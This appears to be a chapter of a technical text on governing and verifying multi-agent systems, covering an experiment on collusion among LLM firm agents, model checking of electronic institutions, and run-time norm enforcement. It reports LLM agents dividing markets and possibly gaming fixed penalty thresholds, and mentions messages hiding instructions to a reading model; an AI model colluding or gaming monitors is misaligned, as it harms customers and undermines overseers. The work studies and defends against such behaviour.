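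The researchers measured collusion by concentration and specialisation. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product, which is 0.5 if two firms split the market equally and 1 if one firm makes all of the product. Specialisation is how much a firm's output differs between the two products, divided by its average output. They compared both measures with the values expected under competition and assigned each run to a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion). A run counts as severe if, for example, concentration is more than 80% above the competitive value.

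| | Ungoverned | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Concentration above the competitive value | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Specialisation above the competitive value (more specialised firm) | 137% | 125% | 27% |

The governance graph lowered the mean tier in all six configurations. The written prohibition helped with two copies of Grok-4 Fast, where the mean fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but with two copies of GPT-5 Mini the mean rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Under the governance graph, these two configurations averaged 1.53 and 2.07.

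The comparison is fair in one important respect, because the researchers fixed the manifest after trying several versions of the institution and then used only new runs for the results. The statistical evidence across models is weaker than 90 independent runs would provide, because runs of the same configuration resemble one another. With the six configurations as the units of comparison, the p-value is 0.031, the lowest this two-sided test can give with six pairs.

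Over the 90 governed runs, the institution issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and suspended a firm 12 times. It took at least one enforcement action in 81 runs, where the first sanction took effect around round five on average. The Controller also rejected 244 suspension requests because the evidence of coordination had not lasted long enough. Firms earned 30 credits and used 24 of them.

The institution penalised violations instead of blocking them, so firms faced no penalty until they had broken the norm. Many broke it repeatedly. No run in any condition reached tier 0, and almost a quarter of the governed runs still ended with strong or severe collusion.

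### What caused the improvement?

The Oracle looks for concentration and specialisation, and the experiment defines success by the same two measures, so the firms faced penalties on the quantities used to judge them. This is not a problem if the aim is to stop firms from dividing products between themselves, since a lower score means less division. But the reason to forbid division is that customers pay too much, and a firm could lower its score by making some of the second product without competing seriously on price.

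The threshold for relief suggests that this is possible. The institution grants relief once concentration is 0.65 or less, but the competitive value in this market is about 0.54. A firm can therefore qualify while concentration is still 21% too high, which the researchers' scale classes as moderate collusion. Concentration in the governed runs averaged 18% too high. That would fit firms that did just enough to avoid fines, but the runs varied widely, and the average doesn't show whether they clustered below the threshold. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds.

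Prices would be a better test, but the pooled results don't include them. They do include total profit, which fell from $79,829 per run without governance to $66,815 with it. The researchers attribute the fall to both weaker collusion and the fines, and only weaker collusion benefits customers.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the penalties, because the governed firms received more frequent and more specific instructions as well as fines. Every round, each governed firm received a notice with its current status, the other firm's status, the possible penalties and advice on how to recover, which was to diversify across products and avoid lasting specialisation. The firms under the written prohibition read the same fixed text each time, with no feedback on how they were doing.

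A published notice, sent to a firm in round 25 of a run with GPT-5 Mini, put the firm's penalty rate at 100% of profits, but the firm's most recent fine dated from round 11. The firm had apparently read about penalties for 14 rounds without paying any.

The experiment therefore supports the combination of monitoring, notices and fines over a fixed prohibition, but it can't show how much each of the three contributed. That would take two more conditions: one in which firms receive the same notices but never pay a fine, and one in which they pay fines but learn of them only from their profits.

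## What can be proved about an institution before agents run under it?

The Cournot experiment took 270 runs to compare how firms behave under three conditions. Other questions about an institution depend only on its specification and need no runs, such as whether the winner of an auction can reach the scene where winners pay. A program can answer this by model checking, which searches every state the institution can reach. If a property fails, the program can usually produce a sequence of messages that leads to the failure, so the designer knows where to look.

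Such a proof is about the rules as written. It assumes that the governors apply them correctly, and it can't show whether the rules are what the market's owners intended.

### Properties worth checking

The designer of an auction house might want to rule out faults like these:

| Property | A fault that breaks it |
|---|---|
| The specification is well-formed | a norm requires a "pay" message that no scene contains |
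| No deadlock | after a tie, the auction enters a state that no message or time-out leads out of |
| Every role can leave | sellers can enter the trade room, but no state lets them out |
| No contradictory norms | one norm obliges the winner to pay in the settlement scene, and another bars debtors from it |
| Every obligation can be fulfilled | the winner must pay, but buyers have no route to the settlement scene |
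| No forbidden state is reachable | two buyers can both own the same box |

ISLANDER's checks on norms, described earlier, would catch the missing "pay" message and the missing route to the settlement scene. Esteva and colleagues also want tools to find "dead parts", which no agent can reach. They point out that a scene may never end if one of its states has no path to a final state. A program can find these faults quickly by following the graphs' arcs, without using any information about what agents might say.

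### An auction in which the winner cannot pay

Suppose a designer labels the arc into the settlement scene "seller" and forgets to add "buyer". Ana wins a box, and the only way out of the auction leads her to the exit. With one buyer and one box, a simple model of this market has six states:

```
1  auction running                   → 2
2  Ana has won, still in the room    → 3
3  Ana has won, between scenes       → 6
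4  Ana has won, in settlement        → 4, 5
5  Ana has won and paid              → 5
6  Ana has won and left unpaid       → 6
```

An arrow from a state to itself means that nothing has to happen next.

Designers express properties of such models in temporal logic, which adds notation about time to ordinary logic. In the version called Computation Tree Logic, or CTL, A means "on every path from here" and E means "on at least one path". G means "at every state along the path", and F means "at some state along the path". The formula

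AG(won → EF paid)

therefore means that in every reachable state where Ana has won, at least one path still leads to a state where she has paid. In short, payment always stays possible.

A model checker computes EF paid by working backwards from the states where Ana has paid, which here is only state 5. It adds every state with an arrow into the set, and repeats this until the set stops growing. This adds state 4, but no other state has an arrow to 4, so the search ends with states 4 and 5. Ana has won in states 2, 3 and 6, which are all reachable and outside the set, so the property fails. ISLANDER's own check would also catch this fault, since buyers can't reach the scene where they have to pay.

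The repair takes two changes. The first is to add "buyer" to the label, so that state 3 leads to 4 as well as to 6. ISLANDER's check then passes. In the model checker, the set grows to include states 3, 2 and 1, but AG(won → EF paid) still fails because the set excludes state 6, which Ana can reach by walking out. The second change is to close the exit to buyers who owe money. State 6 then becomes unreachable, and the property holds.

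A stronger property is AG(won → AF paid), which means that a winner always pays in the end. To check it, the program adds a state to the set only if all the arrows from that state lead into the set. State 4 has an arrow to itself, so it stays out and the property fails. In the counterexample, Ana waits in the settlement scene for ever, and the designer cannot make her pay by adding arcs.

The designer can guarantee something weaker with a time-out. If the time-out replaces the arrow from state 4 to itself with an arrow to a new state 7, where Ana is in default, then AG(won → AF(paid ∨ default)) holds (∨ means "or"). In this model, Ana can't linger on the way to the settlement scene. If she could, the designer would need a deadline there too. The time-out also makes AG(won → EF paid) fail in state 7 unless the designer adds an arrow for late payment.

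### Possible, but with whose help?

An EF proof shows only that a state can be reached if the right agents cooperate. In the double auction, only the trade manager's announcement can get traders out of state w3. A model checker would confirm that leaving always stays possible, because a path out exists, but if the trade manager's program crashes, every trader is stuck.

ISLANDER's graphs can guarantee that a forbidden state is unreachable and that a path stays open, whatever the agents do. They can't guarantee that something will happen unless the institution does it itself, for example by a time-out.

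### Translating scenes for SPIN

Some model checkers use Linear Temporal Logic, or LTL, whose formulas describe what is true of every run. LTL has no E, so a designer can't use it to write directly that something stays possible. Huget, Esteva and colleagues, in *Model Checking Electronic Institutions*, found a way around this in 2002. Their tool translates an ISLANDER scene into MABLE, a programming language for multi-agent systems. The MABLE software then produces input for SPIN, an established model checker for LTL. For each state of the scene, the tool adds a claim that the designer hopes is false, such as

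[](state = W1 → []¬exit)

The sign [] means "always", so the claim is that once the scene has been in state W1, it never ends properly. If SPIN refutes the claim, its counterexample is a run from W1 to a proper ending. If SPIN refutes the claim for every state, the scene can end properly from any of them.

*Model Checking Electronic Institutions* uses as an example the scene in which buyers join the fish market. A buyer sends a login and password, a staff agent accepts or denies the request, and a buyer who fails can try again. When the auction closes, the staff agent informs everyone and the scene ends. All five states in the published graph have a path to the end. Huget and colleagues also suggest testing whether the scene always closes after it has admitted a buyer. The graph fails this test because buyers can keep requesting admission forever.

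The other example is a scene for shutting down the market. An agent called the terminator announces that the market is closing, and three staff agents, the accountant, the agora-keeper and the cerberus, acknowledge this in any order. The graph has six paths to the end, one for each order. Every path needs an acknowledgement from all three, but the specification sets a minimum number of agents only for the terminator. If the market is running without an accountant, the scene can't close. The translation can't reveal this because it replaces all the participants with one program that sends every message.

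That program also treats agents as if they always fulfilled norms about sending messages. Viganò and Colombetti (2007), in *Symbolic Model Checking of Institutions*, object that SPIN may therefore confirm a property that the institution lacks. The objection applies to claims about every run, but not to the tool's standard claims, which test only whether some run reaches the end. For example, the shutdown graph has no loops, so the scene always closes in the MABLE version, but a real accountant could leave it open by not answering.

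### Do the norms leave a way to comply?

The translation to MABLE covers the scenes but not the norms that link them, such as Ana's obligation to pay in another scene. Esteva and colleagues addressed these norms in 2004 by treating a whole run of an institution as one dialogue. They distinguish obligations, which require certain messages to follow others, from integrity norms, which forbid certain combinations of messages. An institution is norm-consistent if agents can complete at least one dialogue that breaks no integrity norm and leaves no obligation pending.

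A program searches for such a dialogue by picking a path through the scenes, filling in the variables in the messages and testing the norms. If a price can be any number, the search may never finish. Esteva and colleagues therefore assume that every variable takes its value from a finite set, which guarantees an answer. The search can still take a long time, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. Four variables with ten possible values each give 10,000 combinations, and eight give 100 million.

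Requiring only one compliant dialogue is a weak test. In the faulty auction, a day on which nobody buys anything creates no debts, so if the protocol allows such a day, the market counts as norm-consistent even though no winner can ever pay. To detect this fault, the designer would have to look for a compliant dialogue that includes a sale.

Viganò, in *A Metamodel for Verifying Institutions*, tests each norm and each event separately. The institutions are written in FIEVeL, a language in which a status such as auctioneer or owner carries powers and obligations. Viganò proposes properties that any institution should have, whatever its purpose. They include the following:

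- Every event that the rules define can happen in at least one run.
- Every norm can come into force.
- An agent can both fulfil and violate each of its obligations.
- Every obligation that comes into force eventually ends.
- No agent can cancel its own obligations.

An institution can work and still fail these tests. In Viganò's example, participants in an auction have the power to bid but are always forbidden to, so every bid would take effect and break a norm. Ana's obligation in ISLANDER's notation would fail the test that every obligation must eventually end, because it has no deadline and she could owe the money for ever.

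Viganò took rules for buying and selling that Cliffe, De Vos and Padget had published, adapted them slightly to FIEVeL, and applied the tests to them. The model checker found two faults in a quarter of a second. The first was that a customer's request obliged the merchant to send the goods, but the merchant could cancel this obligation by refusing. Viganò suggests that a request should oblige the merchant only to answer.

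The second fault concerned payment. If the merchant had already sent the goods, the customer's payment was supposed to count as the merchant's act of transferring ownership. In FIEVeL, two acts linked in this way must have the same actor, and only the merchant had the power to transfer ownership, so the payment could never have this effect. Viganò fixes this by treating the transfer as an event that follows from the payment and needs no actor. The fault depends partly on FIEVeL's rules, since a different language might have allowed one agent's act to count as another's.

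### A Dutch auction that need not end

Viganò and Colombetti used FIEVeL to check a Dutch auction, the kind with falling prices, based on rules that García-Camino and colleagues had published. When a round ends, the auctioneer's duty depends on the number of bidders:

- If one customer has bid, the auctioneer must sell.
- If several have bid, the auctioneer must offer the box again at a higher price.
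- If nobody has bid, the auctioneer must lower the price, or withdraw the box if the price is already at the reserve.

The auctioneer in the model can ignore these duties, as a real one could. FIEVeL records when a norm has been violated, which lets the designer ask what happens if nobody violates one. Four of the properties that Viganò and Colombetti checked show how this works:

| Formula | Meaning | Result |
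|---|---|---|
| EF sold | a sale is possible | holds |
| AF(sold ∨ withdrawn) | every auction ends | fails |
| AF(violated ∨ sold ∨ withdrawn) | every auction ends unless somebody violates a norm | fails |
| E(¬violated U (sold ∨ withdrawn)) | an auction can end without any violation | holds |

The sign ¬ means "not", and U means "until".

AF(sold ∨ withdrawn) had to fail because an auctioneer can refuse to close the auction. The failure of the next formula surprised the researchers because it means an auction can go on forever even if the auctioneer fulfils every duty. In the counterexample, two customers bid at the opening price. The auctioneer has to raise the price, and nobody bids. The auctioneer then has to lower it to the opening price, where the same two customers bid again, so the cycle can repeat without anyone breaking a rule.

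Two programs with an ordinary strategy, such as bidding whenever the price falls below the same fixed threshold, would produce the loop. FM96.5, the early fish-market program, avoided it by picking one of the bidders at random after a set number of ties. García-Camino and colleagues' norms, as Viganò and Colombetti formalised them, do not limit the number of ties.

The last formula is needed because, if the norms contradicted each other, every run would soon contain a violation. The claim "every auction ends unless somebody violates a norm" would then be true even if no auction ever ended. The designer therefore also has to show that at least one auction can end without a violation.

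### Putting agents into the model

A designer who knows more about the agents can prove more. In *Model Checking Normative Agent Organisations*, Dennis, Tinnemeier and Meyer tested one set of norms with three groups of agents. They used the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle about shared resources, and cut it from five agents to three to save time. The agents sit around a table with one stick between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two sticks to eat. If they all pick up the stick on the same side and wait for the other stick, nobody can eat.

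The protocol prevents this deadlock by having odd-numbered agents pick up their right stick first and even-numbered agents their left. Agents can ignore the protocol, but the organisation, written in a language called ORWELL, punishes those that do by taking away their food. It gives food to agents that put down both sticks after eating.

One group of agents followed the protocol. The agents in the second group were identical, so they all reached for the right stick first. The third group acted almost at random, and each agent took at most five actions.

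| Property | Agents that follow the protocol | Identical agents | Near-random agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| If all agents hold their right stick, or all hold their left, at least one has eaten | true (40 min) | false (2 min) | false (16 s) |
| A punished agent never has food | true (40 min) | true (30 min) | false (11 s) |
| An agent that holds only its left stick later gets a reward, or has no food from then on | true (1 h 7 min) | true (1 h 2 min) | true (15 h) |

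The absence of deadlock depends on the agents, since the punishments don't stop identical agents from getting stuck. The second property fails for near-random agents because the organisation feeds any agent that has neither food nor sticks, including one it has just punished. The property holds trivially for agents that follow the protocol, because they should never be punished.

The third property comes closest to a result about agents in general, although the limit of five actions makes it less general than it looks. Its formula was also meant to describe agents that break the protocol, but it describes correct behaviour for an even-numbered agent, which is supposed to pick up its left stick first.

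The most useful finding was a fault in the organisation that the well-behaved agents revealed. At first, the organisation sent no reply when an agent reached for a stick that a neighbour was holding. The agent then assumed that it had the stick and reached for the other one, which broke the protocol. An agent trying to obey the norms lacked the information to do so, which AMELI's failure messages provide. Dennis and colleagues think the fault would have been hard to find with agents of unknown design, because the property that revealed it doesn't hold for agents in general. A violation by a random agent would not have looked suspicious.

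They suggest that the designer could publish a checked, norm-abiding agent as a model for outside developers. The proof would apply only to that agent, so a developer who changed it would have to check the new version.

### Why checking gets expensive

A scene with eight states is easy to check by hand. Ten such scenes running at the same time have 8¹⁰ joint states, or about 1.07 billion, because each scene can be in any of its states regardless of the others. A program that examined a million states a second would need about 18 minutes to check them all, and more than a year for fifteen scenes. This growth is called state explosion, and it gets worse when the model also includes prices, credit and debts.

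The number of combinations is only an upper limit on the number of states an institution can reach. Viganò and Colombetti's model of the Dutch auction with three agents has 30 yes-or-no variables, which give the same 1,073,741,824 combinations, but the rules allow the auction to reach only 64 of them. With four, five and six agents it can reach 126, 260 and 550, and checking all the properties took at most 0.04 seconds on a laptop. But the number of reachable states roughly doubles with each added agent. If that continued, an auction with 30 agents would have more than eight billion.

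To build the model, their program first uses a solver to list the possible steps from one state to the next. The solver found 80 solutions for three agents and 731 for six. The program then uses symbolic model checking, which checks the properties on whole sets of states, stored as compact diagrams of logical formulas. This helps a great deal when the states follow regular patterns and much less otherwise.

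If the ten scenes were independent, the designer could check each one alone and examine 80 states in total. But debts and role changes link them. Whether Ana can pay depends on both the auction and the settlement scene, so the designer can't determine it by checking either one alone.

### What simplified models leave out

Designers usually simplify a model before they check it, and each simplification limits what the check can prove. Viganò and Colombetti reduce all prices to four labels: too high, initial, medium and reserve. These are enough to find the endless loop, but they can't be subtracted from one another, so the model can't show whether a buyer could win two boxes with credit for only one.

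Viganò also assumes that one central program with one clock manages the whole institution. AMELI spreads this work over many scene managers and governors, so a proof from the simpler model does not cover faults that arise when two of those programs are briefly out of sync.

Some simplifications add runs that the real institution doesn't have. If a designer leaves out the constraints on messages, for example, the model accepts messages that a governor would reject. If the model never reaches a forbidden state, the real institution doesn't either. But a path to the exit may exist only in the model, because the real constraint on its last arc is never true. Checking the graphs without their constraints can therefore prove that two buyers never own the same box, but not that every buyer can leave.

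Other simplifications remove runs. Bounded model checking, for example, examines only runs up to a chosen length. Any fault it finds is real, but if it finds none, longer runs may still contain one. In one version of NetBill, the protocol described earlier, a merchant loses the power to send quotes after sending a hundred unsolicited ones. A check limited to 50 messages would never reach that rule.

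Van Binsbergen and colleagues describe an experiment that translates the rule language eFLINT into the input language of nuXmv, a model checker, and uses bounded checking. It can test both that something bad never happens and that something good eventually does. The designer first has to make every set of values finite and close the open types, which are those for which the program would normally request missing information. A system for handling citizens' applications needs open types and unlimited values in practice, because new people register and enter unexpected numbers, but for the check the designer might allow only three citizens and a few amounts.

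eFLINT lets the designer extend one shared specification in two ways, with finite sets for checking and open types for use. This avoids maintaining two copies that could drift apart. The proof still covers only the finite version, so it wouldn't detect a fault that needs a fourth citizen.

### Language models as unpredictable parts

A language model can't be checked the way Dennis and colleagues checked their agents, whose complete rules fitted on a page. The alternative is to treat it like any unknown trader. AgentVerify, a system from 2026, represents an agent as a finite-state machine with the language model as a non-deterministic component, so the checker considers every output the machine allows at each step. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), reports that AgentVerify checks separate sets of temporal-logic rules for the agent's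 memory, its use of tools and skills, and the points where a person must take part.

In the earlier payment example, the clerk's model might propose a payment, try to pay, ask a question or produce nonsense. If no sequence of these choices leads to a payment above 10,000 euros without approval, the rule holds however badly the model behaves. The Barcelona group wanted this guarantee for its traders, and it has the same limit here. Because the check allows for any behavior by the model, including doing nothing, it can't prove that the supplier ever gets paid.

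The finite-state machine must also include everything the agent can do. If the agent has a second way to send money that the machine leaves out, the proof doesn't cover it. Dantas and colleagues rate AgentVerify as having a high risk of bias, so its reported results are weaker evidence than its reasoning.

Simple structural checks are still useful. AgentProof, another system in the survey, checks the graphs that developers draw of an agent's steps, much as ISLANDER checks scenes. In a test of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% failed a rule that required a human check. AgentProof can check a graph of 5,000 nodes in under a second. But developers have to draw the graph in advance, and many language-model agents decide their next steps as they go. According to Dantas and colleagues, existing verified systems handle plans of only 5 to 30 actions.

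Checking is harder in principle when there are several agents. The time needed to check a CTL formula against a single model grows in proportion to the model's size. When the designer describes each agent separately and the checker has to combine the descriptions, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, and every known method for solving such problems takes exponential time in the worst case.

The survey includes only two studies that verify systems of several agents, and neither treats the agents as separate processes running side by side. One combines a group of robots into a single automaton, and the other, AgentVerify, uses a single finite-state machine. Checking each agent alone would take less work but would miss collusion and failures that spread from one agent to the next. Dantas and colleagues suggest contracts between agents, in which each agent's proven behaviour becomes an assumption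 in the proof about its neighbours. They list this as a direction for research and report no method that works for agents connected in arbitrary ways. An institution makes the task easier, because its designer decides in advance who can send what to whom, but the verification still has to combine the scenes.

The hardest questions are about what an agent can achieve against the will of others, such as whether Ana can leave the trade room even if every other agent tries to keep her there. Alternating-time Temporal Logic can express these questions, which CTL can't, and checking its formulas is practical if every agent sees the complete state of the system. If agents have private information, as market traders and language-model agents do, and also remember everything they have seen, no algorithm can answer all such questions. The designer can avoid the question in Ana's case by adding a time-out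 to w3 that lets traders leave without depending on another agent.

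## What can still go wrong at run time when the specification is correct?

Suppose a designer has proved that two buyers can never own the same box of fish. The proof applies to a running market only if every relevant action goes through a governor, the software applies the rules as written, and the record it consults matches what has happened. Even when all three conditions hold, governors cannot enforce some norms, because a governor has to decide whether to allow an action before anyone knows what the agent will do next.

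### Every relevant action has to reach the governor

Security researchers call this requirement complete mediation. It comes from work on reference monitors, the parts of an operating system that check each program's requests to use files and devices. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider pairs it with isolation, which means the monitored program must not be able to change the monitor's state. AMELI isolates its scene managers in a layer that outside agents can't reach. AMELI can't provide complete mediation on its own, because agents may have other connections to the bank or the warehouse.

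Complete mediation also depends on how the designer defines an action. Schneider's example is a policy that forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. A monitor enforces this only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending a message, and a large system can have many.

It is often easier to restrict an effect than to list every action that agents might attempt to cause it. If a company's bank accepts orders only from the cashier, no other order moves any money, whatever the agents attempt.

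Schneider notes that a monitor doesn't have to receive steps that would leave its state unchanged, so designers can reduce its load with a filter that lets those steps proceed without sending them to the monitor. The filter then needs the same protection as the monitor.

### The software has to follow the specification

AMELI interprets the specification file directly, so the same interpreter runs every institution, and a fault in it affects them all. Esteva and colleagues demonstrate AMELI on a run of the double auction but do not prove that the interpreter is correct. AMELI's rules for obligations can also differ from the literal meaning of the norm schema, as they do when an obligation requires two messages. A property that a designer proves from the literal reading may therefore not hold when AMELI runs the institution.

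A proof can extend to the code. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, did this for programs that control how language-model agents share data. Khan first proved in an abstract model that a certain error can't occur, then used Verus, a verification tool for the programming language Rust, to prove that the running code does only what the model allows. The version that uses locks took 31 separate proof steps. This leaves the operator with less to trust, but the result still depends on two axioms about how the code represents data and on the correctness of Rust's standard lock, and it doesn't cover whether the program always makes progress.

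The software that delivers AMELI's messages can fail too. If the auctioneer's calls of 11 and 10 euros arrived in reverse order, a buyer's program would use 11 euros as the current price after it had already dropped to 10.

The software must also be fast enough. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, mention real-time systems in which the monitor can't finish computing in time. In the fast auctions that MASFIT served, a check that took longer than a quarter of a second would finish after the price had changed. Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, in *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, warn that a norm can be enforceable in theory but not in practice.

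### The record has to match the world

The fish market's record is the authority on bids, but other facts must come from outside the institution, such as whether a bank transfer has arrived or whether a box contains cod. If such a fact is recorded incorrectly, or if an agent can edit the record, a governor can apply the right rule correctly and still allow a forbidden act.

In buildings, even a correct record can go out of date after a verifier refuses a command to the cooling system, because the rooms may keep warming. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* therefore requires a certified fallback, a control policy that engineers have already checked, to take over whenever the verifier refuses a command. It also requires monitoring after permitted commands, because sensors drift and the verifier's model of the building contains errors.

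The record is often incomplete rather than wrong. In *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014), a monitor can return three results: the agent violated the norm, it did not, or undefined. In the paper's example, the speed limit on a stretch of ring road is 60 mph, and cars drive at 60, 70 or 80. The camera detects only whether a car is going faster than 70. A car at 80 has violated the norm, but the result for a slower car is undefined because the camera gives the same reading at 60 and 70.

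A better camera would solve the problem but may cost too much. Alechina and colleagues instead replace the norm with one the monitor can check, here a limit of 70. Their algorithm finds a replacement that misses as few violations of the original norm as possible. On a long motorway, the operator might have to choose between enforcing the exact limit in a few places with accurate cameras and enforcing a looser limit in more places with cheap ones.

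The same thing can happen to a payment deadline. Suppose buyers must pay within an hour, but the bank reports payments only once, in the evening, without the time of day. The market can then enforce only same-day payment. Alechina and colleagues argue that agents and designers need to know which norm is actually in force. Agents need this to decide whether to comply, and designers need it to check the specification, since a proof that relies on a fine after one hour doesn't apply to a market that can't detect late payment until the evening.

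### A valid message with unchecked content

Alechina and colleagues also discuss a university that requires lecturers to return feedback to students by a deadline. A program can't easily determine whether the feedback is good. It can check that the message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text on each part of the work, but a lecturer could meet that standard with empty phrases.

This problem could hardly arise with BIGWire's demand for fish, where only quantity and price mattered. Language-model agents can read and write prose, and designers have good reasons to let them. For example, a clerk's agent that proposes a payment could add a sentence explaining what the payment is for. The governor can check that the sender is a clerk, the scene is in the right state and the amount is a number. But the sentence might be false, reveal another supplier's confidential price, or contain an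 instruction to the model that reads it. If the specification doesn't describe the sentence's content, no constraint or norm applies to that content, and the message is valid.

The designer can at least make sure that the execution state never depends on free text. If only a separate `cancel` message could cancel an appointment, the appointment in Chugh and colleagues' scheduling experiment would have stayed in the record despite the false claim. The recipient might still believe the claim and stay away, but that would break the protocol's rules only if attendance was an obligation.

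The designer could go further and replace free text with a fixed list of reasons, but that would remove much of what makes a language model useful. Alternatively, a second language model could check each text before delivery, though it would sometimes be wrong. The designer could measure how often this check fails but could not prove that it never does.

### Two buyers, one box

The record can also be wrong because there are several copies of it. Suppose the auctioneer has called 10 euros, and Ana and another buyer, Ben, say "mine" at almost the same time. To save time, this market lets each governor decide from its own copy of the record.

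| Time | Ana's governor | Ben's governor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | its copy lists the box as on offer at 10 | its copy lists the box as on offer at 10 |
| 5 ms | accepts Ana's bid | |
| 8 ms | | accepts Ben's bid |
| 30 ms | receives news of Ben's purchase | receives news of Ana's purchase |

Both governors applied the correct rule, but Ben's used a copy of the market's records that was three milliseconds out of date, so the box now has two owners. The designer had proved that this can't happen, but the proof treated checking a bid and recording it as one step. In this market, a second bid can arrive between the two.

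AMELI avoids the problem within a scene because the scene manager takes the bids one at a time, so Ben's fails. This isn't enough for norms that span several scenes. If Ana takes part in two auctions with 10 euros of credit, and each scene manager reads her credit before the other has subtracted a purchase, she can spend the same 10 euros twice.

With language models, the gap between reading and acting is much longer than a few milliseconds. Khan describes an agent that reads a trip date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight reservation. During that time, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The first agent then books the flight for the 14th, even though every component worked as intended.

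In Khan's tests with GPT-4o, agents acted on outdated data in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions on three kinds of task. Khan designed the tasks at both extremes to produce such results, so the figures show how much the error rate depends on the task, but they don't measure how common the error is in practice. In deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, Khan also reproduced a related fault in which one update silently overwrites another.

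One remedy is to lock the data while an agent is working with it. In Khan's tests, this multiplied the cost by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other remedy lets agents work freely but rejects a write if the data the agent read has since changed. This increased the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) by about 8% on one task, with no clear increase on the others.

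An ordinary governor might not catch the outdated booking, because a flight on 14 June is a valid booking. If the designer wrote the message in ISLANDER's notation as `book(!date)`, the booking for the 14th would fail once the recorded date is 21 June. This check covers only the values the designer includes in the pattern. For example, if the agent chose the flight because of a budget that has since changed, the booking still goes through.

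A single, up-to-date record doesn't determine which agent should get a scarce resource. In a building, each permitted command can use up some of the room for temperatures to rise, leaving less for the next agent. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* points out that checking requests one at a time encourages agents to race for this shared capacity. An agent might ask for more than it needs just to be first. The paper proposes a separate rule for dividing the capacity.

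### What a single sequence costs

Sending every message through a scene manager takes extra traffic. Suppose a trader announces something to four listeners, and the scene manager accepts it. Esteva and colleagues' description of the route gives this count:

| Message | Number |
|---|---|
| the sender's request to its governor | 1 |
| the governor's "agree" | 1 |
| the governor's request to the scene manager | 1 |
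| from the scene manager to the listeners' governors | 4 |
| from those governors to the listeners | 4 |
| the governor's "success" to the sender | 1 |
| **Total** | **12** |

The announcement would take four messages if sent directly. Reaching n listeners takes 2n + 4 messages through the governors and n directly, so the relative overhead is highest for private messages. BIGWire's demand, which goes only to the trade manager, takes six messages instead of one. The count leaves out the scene manager's reply to the sender's governor, which would raise the announcement's total from 12 to 13, and any further messages that keep the governors' copies of the record up to date. Messages between programs on the same machine add little overhead, but AMELI can also spread its programs over several machines.

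In *MANET*, Tampitsikas, Bromuri and Schumacher object that designs with governor agents turn even simple resources into communicating agents, which makes applications require a lot of computation. They propose that the agents' software environment apply the rules itself. This could remove some messages between infrastructure agents, but the environment would still have to check every event.

Law-Governed Interaction, which the computer scientist Naftaly Minsky developed from the 1990s on, removes the central program, so no single program has to handle everyone's traffic. Every agent has its own controller, and all the controllers in a group apply the same rules, called the law. Each controller keeps a state for its own agent only, such as the agent's remaining credit. When the agent sends a message, its controller uses the law and this state to decide whether to forward it. The recipient's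 controller then decides whether to deliver it. If one request can cover all four listeners, the announcement takes nine messages: one to the sender's controller, four between controllers and four to the listeners.

Schneider explains that such local enforcement works well when all the events a policy depends on occur at one component. That component can then enforce the policy alone, so the others need to trust only that component, and it has less to communicate. Ana's credit limit is a good example, because all her purchases pass through her controller. Her debt is another, because her controller can record it and follow up when payment is due. AMELI's governors already track debts in much the same way.

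Norms that involve several agents are harder to check. Ana's controller can't determine from its own state whether Ben has just bought the box, whether a room has reached its maximum number of buyers, whether someone else has bid higher, or how much of a shared budget is left.

The designer can sometimes rewrite such a norm in local terms. If two clerks share 12,000 euros, each clerk's controller could enforce a limit of 6,000. But this is stricter than the original norm, because neither clerk could spend 8,000 even if the other spent nothing. In the fish auction, the auctioneer's controller could hold a token for each box and give it to the first valid bidder. No controller can copy a token, so each box has one owner. But every bid for a box must then go to the auctioneer's controller, which therefore acts as a scene manager.

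Other norms do not lend themselves to tokens. To detect two firms dividing a market, a program has to combine evidence about both. *Norm Monitoring Through Observation Sharing*, by Testerink, Dastani and Meyer, studies a network of monitors that detect violations by sharing observations, so that no single monitor has to collect all the evidence.

### Norms about what must eventually happen

Even if mediation is complete, the software is correct and the record is up to date, a governor can prevent bids before the round opens but cannot ensure that a buyer eventually pays. Schneider explains this difference for monitors that watch a program and can only halt it.

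Such a monitor has only the steps so far to go on, so it can enforce only policies that judge each run by itself. It must also halt a run that has become unacceptable, even if later steps would put it right, because the program might stop there. And it must detect every violation after a finite number of steps. Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties. In symbols, a set P of acceptable runs is a safety property if

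σ ∉ P → ∃i ∀τ: σ[..i]τ ∉ P

This means that every unacceptable run σ contains a point i after which no continuation τ can make it acceptable. "Nobody bids before the round opens" fits the definition, since a premature bid stays premature whatever follows. "Ana eventually pays" does not, because she could always pay later. A halting monitor could guarantee that no run ends with an unpaid box only by stopping her from buying it.

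Schneider gives a similar example from electronic commerce. Once a customer pays for a service, a monitor can prevent the provider from doing anything except delivering it, but the provider can still do nothing, as Ana can.

Some policies fail an earlier condition because a single run isn't enough to tell whether they were followed. For example, whether a message gives away a secret depends on what the agent would have written if the secret had been different, which a record of one run doesn't show. The rule that firms must choose their quantities independently has the same problem.

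Adding a deadline lets a monitor check the payment norm. Suppose Ana must pay within three hours, and a clock sends the monitor a tick every hour. The sequence "accept, tick, tick, tick" is still acceptable. A fourth tick without a payment is a violation, and later events cannot undo it.

Alechina and colleagues give a simple algorithm for obligations with deadlines. Adapted to a single purchase, it needs one yes-or-no variable:

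```
owes = false
for each new state:
    if Ana has just accepted the lot:  owes = true
    if owes and the deadline has come and Ana has not paid:
        report a violation and stop
    else if owes and Ana has paid:  owes = false
```

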